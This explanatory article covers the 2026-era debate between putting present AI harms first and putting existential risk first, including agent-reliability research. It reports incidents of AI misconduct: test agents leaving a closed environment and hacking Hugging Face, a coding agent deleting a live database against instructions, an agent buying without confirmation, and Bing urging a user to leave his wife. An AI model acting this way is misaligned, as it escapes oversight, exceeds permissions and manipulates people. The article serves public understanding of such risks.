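# Improving AI for today's users as an alternative to a focus on existential risk

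## What the disagreement is about

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI), or on the rules for it, disagree about which of its dangers and failings to deal with first. Some think researchers and governments should start with the systems people already use, which make mistakes, serve some groups worse than others and remain out of reach for many. Others would start with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many refuse to choose between the two. The disagreement had existed for years before it became a public quarrel in 2023. It grew much louder in September 2026, when a young researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

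### The systems in question

Most of the current argument concerns language models, programs that take in text and produce a likely continuation of it. Developers first run a model over vast amounts of data and adjust it until it predicts well, a stage they call pretraining. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, uses a language model to reply to what a user types. An AI agent uses one to take actions over several steps, such as running code or making purchases.

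Office workers, students and patients with a question for their doctor may all use a chatbot. Agents have changed the work of programmers in particular. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a large and growing proportion of them no longer write programs and instead supervise agents, which can create subagents for parts of a job. A chatbot's false statement usually causes harm when a person believes it or acts on it, but an agent can cause harm directly because its mistake may itself be an action.

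The word "AI" also covers systems that don't hold conversations, and some of the best-known harms come from those. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe how the Dutch tax authority, relying on risk profiles it had made with AI, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding repayment. A family could suffer this without ever having used an AI product, so "today's users" is a slightly narrow phrase for the people at issue, who include those on whom someone else uses AI.

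The linguist Emily Bender thinks the term "AI" is misleading. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth and argues that it names no coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. Even if one doesn't fully accept her argument, the term creates a practical difficulty, because two people can argue about "AI risk" while one is thinking of a fraud-scoring program and the other of a machine that nobody has built yet.

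That unbuilt machine is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds across a wide range of work. The term has no precise definition. Those who fear it worry about alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. They often expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, which The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) explains as a stage at which AI systems essentially design and train their successors with little human involvement. Existential risk is broader than extinction, since a permanent loss of human control over the future could count even if everyone survived. Public discussion is mostly about extinction, though, and people in the technology world call their private estimate of its probability their "p(doom)".

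### The statement of May 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but it also angered researchers who might have seemed natural allies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that people already working on the social risks of AI thought the letter gave far too much attention to speculative dangers and disregarded harm the industry was doing at the time.

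The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction by AI with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war, and said that reducing the risk of it should be "a global priority". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

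The same day, the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, replied that most of the signatories were academics with no job in the industry. That answers the simplest version of the charge, but the companies' chiefs signed too, and warning that a product is immensely powerful is not obviously bad for the product.

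Other critics were less concerned with who had signed the warning than with whom it left out. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others, already live with threats from these systems. She argued that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the earlier harms did not matter. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns grow so fast as one looks further ahead that planning around distant forecasts becomes impractical, and that debate should turn to real problems for which people have already proposed solutions.

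Brauner and Chan most often heard the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. The Center had tried to preempt this complaint by saying in its press release that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks that society had to deal with. But most people read only the one-sentence statement, which included none of this.

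### The row of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a series of posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the posts at length, and *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that they reached more than 100 million people overnight.

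Part of their force came from a colleague who was staying, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the post that opens CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A summary in The Korea Times mistakenly attributed his estimate to Anthropic.

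Both men also limited the claim to a system that does not yet exist. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. The two whistle-blowers and their critics therefore hardly differ on whether today's chatbots could end humanity.

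In July, before the warning, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace the most advanced work. After the warning, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for laboratories and countries to cooperate on pacing.

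People with other priorities soon replied. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote that he worried less about AI destroying humanity than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc AI is already causing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected chiefly to the reporting. He thought journalists had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and so had let the industry set the terms of the debate. His objection would be much weaker if the case for alarm could be made with arguments that outsiders can check. Someone could share Franzen's worry and still want strict limits on powerful AI.

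The argument continued as the year ended. In late November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency". TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* paired that remark with a columnist's admission that he had seen no convincing evidence of superintelligence about to wipe out life on earth. At about the same time, CNN interviewed Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific publication and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said, much as critics of the 2023 letter had, that talk of future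 autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies.

### Three positions and some bad labels

Supporters of the present-first view think the problems of AI systems now in use should take priority over existential risk. They want work on AI to make those systems reliable, fair and widely accessible. Some think an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible. Others expect only that change will be slow, as in the "normal technology" view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity.

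The catastrophe-first view is that preventing an AI-caused catastrophe should take priority, because the loss would be vast and irreversible. Someone can hold this view and still regard biased or unreliable systems as a serious wrong.

People who take the joint view want to address present problems and catastrophic risks together because they think the two share many causes and remedies. Brauner and Chan, who take this view, name two shared causes: developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems without enough checks.

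People don't fit neatly into these positions. Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotyped camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", mainly to challenge the stereotypes, and find that members of both distrust the companies' sense of responsibility and support many of the same policies. Other people fit neither stereotype. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers distrust extinction odds and see little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but they want governments and developers to deal with the terrible damage such tools could do.

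The common labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe the two concerns poorly. Bias and unreliability may last for as long as people use these systems, and loss of control may not be distant, since Coxon's warning concerned the end of this decade. The words also carry a judgement, as Bristow and colleagues point out, because "near-term" can make people who care about discrimination seem short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters the other side. "Ethics" and "safety" don't separate the concerns well either, because concern for future generations is ethical, and a biased system used by the police is a safety problem for the people it misjudges. "Present-first" and "catastrophe-first" are somewhat better because they indicate only which concern takes priority, without implying when either problem will occur.

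### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how large the catastrophic risk is and how soon it could arrive. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate will ask different things of a government than someone who thinks the probability is negligible, even if they agree on every moral question. Bristow and colleagues treat this difference as one of the causes of the dispute, leading to later disagreements over urgency and money. They also find that the two sides differ in their values. One side tends to count the interests of the greatest number, including future people, while the other gives priority to those who now carry the heaviest burdens.

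There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds that AI will cause human extinction, so people must also decide how to act under uncertainty. A small or unknown chance of an enormous loss might outweigh harm already documented, or the evidence for it might be too weak to guide policy.

People also disagree about whether the two kinds of work compete. If money, talent and political attention are more or less fixed, effort spent on future systems leaves less for helping people whom present systems are failing, and vice versa. The order of priority matters much less if the same audits and research serve both purposes.

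The remaining question is whether markets would fix present problems unaided. A company has a commercial reason to repair a chatbot that keeps misleading its customers. If that reason is enough to get such problems fixed, campaigners and public funders might do better to work on dangers that no customer pays to reduce. But this commercial incentive does not protect people who are not customers, such as the families the Dutch tax authority accused of fraud.

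## The case for putting today's users first

Some people who favor putting today's users first point to the harm AI systems have already done. Others cite the history of how technologies spread, or have doubts about the superintelligence that Coxon and Hubinger warned of. These arguments rest on different evidence, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

### Harm that has already happened

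Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the institute Gebru founded, make the first argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024). They list wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also describe harms to workers, including wage theft through management software. Contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labeling disturbing material so that chatbots can avoid producing it. Employers lay people off, then rehire them at lower pay to correct AI output. Many of these people never chose to use AI, and neither did the families in the Dutch fraud scandal.

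The case for putting today's users first is partly practical. A wrongful arrest has a victim and a police force that made the arrest, and outsiders can often measure the underlying fault. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, and Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached about 35% for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Campaigners can take a result like that to the company that sells the program, demand a repair and test the next version. Nobody can sue a company over an extinction that hasn't happened, or check whether last year's remedy reduced the risk of one. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that Whittaker co-founded, wants companies to demonstrate that their systems do no harm, so that the public doesn't have to discover the harm afterwards.

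Bender and Hanna also object to the research behind the warnings. They want policy to rest on studies that others can repeat, and they complain that companies publish claims nobody can check. OpenAI, for instance, claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but would not share or describe that data.

Their account of the technology has held up less well. In Scientific American they called language models enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype, told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that AI was already writing most software code. But the argument about harm doesn't depend on the machines being stupid, because an arrest is just as wrongful when the software behind it is clever.

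A bigger difficulty is that many present harms have no obvious culprit. Investigators can usually tell whether a car crashed because the product failed, but researchers still disagree about how social media feeds have affected their users, as Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Bender and Hanna worry that plausible synthetic text is polluting public information. That damage will be just as hard to attribute to one company.

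### Why AI might spread slowly

That essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), is the main statement of the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect it to change society through the same slow channels as earlier inventions. The word is slightly misleading, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal and expect AI to matter on that scale. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title.

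"AI as Normal Technology" separates methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technique, such as a language model, and an application is a product built with it. Adoption is people's decision to use the product. The wider spread of its use, which the paper calls diffusion, may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, one company builds a better language model, another turns it into a research tool for lawyers, and someone then has to persuade law firms to use it. Because each step takes time, a sudden advance in methods may reach the economy only gradually.

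Tests of AI mostly measure methods, so they can make progress towards useful work look faster than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam rewards recalling legal knowledge, which language models do well, and tests little of what lawyers do for clients.

Their chief historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which meant changing how they hired and trained workers and giving them more autonomy. They had to learn this by experiment, industry by industry.

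Narayanan and Kapoor add that the need for safety slows adoption further in dangerous work. They cite a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool was therefore relying partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made, which weren't available when it had to predict new cases.

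The sepsis tool gives hospitals a strong reason to adopt AI slowly. It is weaker evidence that they do, because hospitals were already using it widely when outside researchers tested it and found that it performed poorly. The example may support Bender and Hanna more than the claim that adoption is slow.

The figures on everyday use are more helpful, though they are getting old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The following year, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that under 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI had released them. Even when a company releases a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, they may not use it for years.

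Programming has since tested the thesis harder than any other occupation. The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but about a year later Narayanan told Mounk that adoption had been fastest in that field. So adoption can be quick where the work is digital and mistakes are easy to undo. The narrower claim that quick adoption did not make engineers redundant has held up better. Narayanan argued that engineers had kept their jobs because they decide what to build, check the result and answer for it, even though AI now writes much of the code. Mounk asked why later systems wouldn't take over those tasks too.

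### Why inequality ranks above takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably go on becoming more capable, but they dispute that capability turns into power by itself, since people decide which systems may spend money, run machinery or make decisions about others. Businesses try a new system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They expect further protection from methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic cut-outs and strict limits on what a program may access.

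If people keep control of AI, the worst dangers come from how they choose to use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality and concentrated power. AI would amplify existing conflicts, much as the Industrial Revolution enriched factory owners while workers crowded into harsh conditions in the new cities. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, one that may be zero, and they don't trust published estimates of its probability. They also fear that defending against superintelligence by putting AI under the control of a few trusted companies and governments would concentrate power further.

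### Attackers do not have to wait

A hospital may need twenty years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers needs a capable model and some skill, and doesn't have to wait for any institution to change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, presents biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

An AI agent acting on its own would not have to wait for institutions to adopt it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor summarised their thesis as the claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is difficult to reconcile with that summary, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. Mounk says in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the agents left a closed test environment to search the internet for solutions to their test problems, and that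 many of them coordinated as they did so. If such a test counts as deployment, then deployment can happen before any customer adopts the system, and slow adoption does not protect against the risks of such tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. This safety argument doesn't rely on slow adoption. In their guide, they explain that it barely overlaps with their economic argument, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

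On misuse, they point out that a model often cannot tell what a request is for. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password, may look like a marketing email, and the other steps in the attack, such as reading public profiles, may look innocent too. Training the model to refuse such requests would hamper honest users, and a determined attacker could still get each piece separately. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and better-protected operating systems. They would rely on screening and on controls over dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons. The same barriers would obstruct a misaligned agent. Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before an attacker finds them, as Google has done for open-source programs.

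The phishing example is convincing, but this reply makes hospitals, utilities and laboratory suppliers responsible for defence, and the rest of the essay is about how slowly such organisations change. An attacker can try a new model the week it appears, while a water company may take years to replace a vulnerable system. Slow diffusion could therefore delay the defences more than the attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, themselves call resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm from shocks and recover from them, the most neglected part of managing AI's risks. Anyone who relies on this reply should want governments to spend heavily on those defences now.

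### The exception Narayanan added

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected their framework to hold even if AI began to improve itself. They argued that the main limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan (2026) was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, because he thought no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He did expect future jobs to be radically different.

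His critics think the exception will soon become the norm. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and end with models so capable that the supposed limits no longer matter.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published some evidence on this in a study commissioned by Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though "with substantial uncertainty",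 and that Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from the public report. Other sceptics observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities, which would explain part of the gain.

A doubled pace is impressive but falls well short of an explosion. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam had estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he said he could be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with easily verified answers, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended research. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether that gap is closing.

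The original essay treated the speed of progress in methods as not directly relevant to AI's impacts. Since July 2026, the exception has given people who hold the normal technology view a reason to keep watching the laboratories, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly.

### Doubts about imminent superintelligence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks superintelligence will probably come eventually, but he disputes the claim that it might kill everyone within a few years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus defended Coxon against smears and accepted his account of what AI researchers believe. But Marcus saw little reason to think that building AI teaches anyone how the rest of the world works.

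Marcus also thinks the warnings don't explain how a superintelligent machine would kill every human being, including those who fight back, even if it wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it. He says he has never seen a sophisticated answer. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He thinks such writers underestimate people and know nothing about war.

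This is a good reply to anyone who feels sure that extinction is close, but a weaker one to the worry about a permanent loss of human control. Also, a person who expects to lose to a stronger chess player usually can't say which moves will beat them.

Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that in October Marcus predicted AI would cause human deaths and called both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. But he also believes that a decade of talk about doom has mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

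Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, doubts that AI will cause human extinction, though he has suggested that it may already have reached something like general human ability. In his interview with Mounk, he put extinction by AI in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow, and said the existential risks people really understand are biological warfare and possibly nuclear war. But if attackers can use AI to help make a biological weapon, the dangers of AI and biological warfare may be connected.

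Philip Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about framing, and he hardly argues about the odds. He thinks Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions exceed everyone else's comprehension, and that warnings of doom flatter the same men. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball's argument may well explain why so many people believed Coxon at once, but it can't show that Coxon was wrong. It also fits Geoffrey Hinton badly. Ball himself recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and that in September Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

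### Improve it or refuse it

People who want to put present systems first disagree about whether to improve them or resist their use. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread, with care, because they expect large benefits. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they criticise people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and work mainly to limit AI's use. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

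In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the word "normal", arguing that it places AI in a story where technology always moves in one direction and everyone else must adjust. She draws on the historian David Noble, who held that engineers present themselves as neutral servants of progress while working to satisfy company owners and government agencies. She says the industry wrongly tells people they have no choice, whether it predicts doom or abundance.

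Some of this criticism misreads Narayanan and Kapoor. Watters takes "normal" to mean mundane, which they have repeatedly denied, and they too reject the idea that technology determines its own course. She also asks what changed between their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, and the essay that called AI normal. *At a glance*, their list of essays, explains that the book dealt with dubious and harmful applications already in use, whereas the newer work looks ahead. But Watters's deeper objection is that AI is a major problem for society whether or not it works, so a better product would not satisfy her.

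Some people are already refusing AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to mass opposition to data centres and to bans on AI in classrooms. In 2019 the AI Now Institute asked regulators to prohibit important decisions about people's lives from relying on software that is supposed to read emotions. Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject some products, since their book defines snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised".

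Anyone who wants to improve an AI system therefore has to ask first whether the improvement would help people. Fixing speech recognition that mishears certain accents helps its users because they want what it does. A program meant to predict something unpredictable will still be wrong after years of work, and that work may make it seem more respectable. Sometimes greater accuracy adds to the harm. A camera network that recognises every face equally well treats people more fairly but also makes surveillance more effective, and software that cheats workers of wages may be doing exactly what their employer bought it to do. Wider access can also be unwelcome, for example if the parents and teachers at a school have decided against the product.

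Chatbot advice for people who can't afford a lawyer or a doctor is harder to judge. Bender and Hanna distrust chatbots as substitutes for such professionals, while Kapoor and colleagues object to banning chatbots from giving legal advice. Much depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether the person would otherwise have had any.

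## Making systems reliable

Unreliability was the most common worry among the Claude users interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Of these, 26.7% worried about unreliability, which included hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), fake citations and the work of checking everything. One employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince the chatbot that it was wrong. Jobs and the economy were the second most common worry, at 22.3%.

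The survey left out people who had given up on chatbots or never tried one, and Claude itself sorted the answers. Respondents could name several worries, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of them put unreliability first. 81% also said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. On the whole, they find the product useful and would like it to be wrong less often.

### What an average hides

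Developers usually test an AI agent on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report the percentage it completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this percentage leaves out much of what a user needs to know.

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails on the same kind of request, so its owner can send those requests to a person. The other fails at random, so someone has to check everything it does. The failures may also differ in severity. Misnaming a folder wastes a few seconds and deleting a shared drive can waste weeks, but each counts as one failure in an accuracy score.

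Rabanser and colleagues give examples of agents that failed badly after release. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without its user's confirmation. New York City's official chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by most of the same team, adds that ten journalists asked the New York chatbot the same question and got different, incorrect answers.

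Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car making learned long ago not to rely on averages. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from such fields (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and divided them into 12 metrics.

### Consistency

A consistent agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The agent's outcome consistency is the mean, over all tasks, of

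(2*p* − 1)²

If two agents each attempt two tasks repeatedly and succeed half the time overall, an ordinary benchmark would report 50% for both, but their outcome consistency can differ. Suppose the first agent always solves task 1 and never solves task 2. Each task then scores 1 for consistency, and so does the agent. If the second agent solves each task on half of its attempts, both tasks score 0, and so does the agent.

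The formula scores predictable failure as highly as predictable success. An agent that fails every task on every attempt also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Running each task only a few times inflates the score. The Princeton team ran each task five times, and five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so an agent that succeeded by chance half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

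Inconsistency matters even when most answers are right. If an airline's agent approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two, some customers lose money that others in the same position receive, and the airline may face a lawsuit. The team also checks whether an agent takes the same kinds of action each time, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. It is hard for a company to budget for an agent if the cost of the same job varies fiftyfold.

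Consistency isn't always a virtue, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks for ten story ideas doesn't want the same ten tomorrow.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is how well an agent performs when conditions change. The researchers divide its accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1. To alter the conditions, they make tools fail or time out, change the format of dates and the names of data fields, and reword the instructions. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same service as one who writes "cancel my subscription".

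An agent is predictable if its stated confidence helps users judge when to trust it. This depends partly on calibration, the match between the agent's confidence and how often it is right. A code-review program that reports 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time is poorly calibrated. Predictability also depends on discrimination, which is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. A program that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help users find the wrong answers.

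Air Canada's chatbot shows the harm that poor predictability can cause. It told a customer who was travelling to a family funeral that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and nothing in the reply suggested doubt. When he sued, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

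Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how bad the results are. To score it, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Their tests don't cover deliberate attacks or the broader question of whether an agent pursues the right goals.

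### What the Princeton tests found

The team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

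Besides running each task five times, the researchers used another model to help write five paraphrases of every instruction. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Where a model allowed it, they set to zero its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. This should make a model's behaviour steadier than in ordinary use, so the results may overstate reliability.

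Over those two years of releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. All three companies' models had similar scores, so changing supplier wouldn't solve the problem.

Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when the researchers reworded a request, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Calibration clearly improved in newer models, but on GAIA discrimination stagnated or got worse. A newer agent may therefore estimate its overall success rate more accurately without being any better at identifying which tasks it has failed.

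The team's online results allow a closer comparison of two OpenAI models on τ-bench. The figures below come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. All the measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
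| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and overall reliability by only 8, which looks like the lag the team describes. But reliability started much closer to the top of its scale. The failure rate fell by about half and the distance from a perfect reliability score by about two fifths, so by this measure reliability improved almost as much as accuracy. This comparison covers one pair of models on 26 tasks, and the two may have run with different reasoning settings. The results on GAIA are still poor, but the comparison suggests that the size of the gap depends partly on how one measures progress.

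Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, while GPT-5.2 scored only 0.57.

Despite its high safety score of 0.96, GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of tasks. In those tasks, the average severity was 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. At that rate, an airline handling a thousand such requests a day could expect violations in about 64 of them. The most common violation across the models was a financial mistake, such as refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged what counted as a violation, and it may have made mistakes.

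*New Paper*, a February 2026 blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an early draft, gave lower consistency figures, ranging from 30% to 75%. The team later corrected its outcome-consistency calculation after readers spotted a mistake, so the older range isn't comparable with the scores in the table.

### How small errors add up

Agents often have to complete many steps in a row. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it completes the job about 82% of the time. To complete the job 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

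This calculation assumes that every step has to succeed and that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. Real agents can do better, because they sometimes notice an error and try again, but they can also do worse. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long exchanges had gone badly wrong, including one in which the chatbot tried to persuade a user to leave his wife. When several agents work together, one can build on another's mistake. Princeton CITP says it is an open research question when such arrangements amplify or dampen errors.

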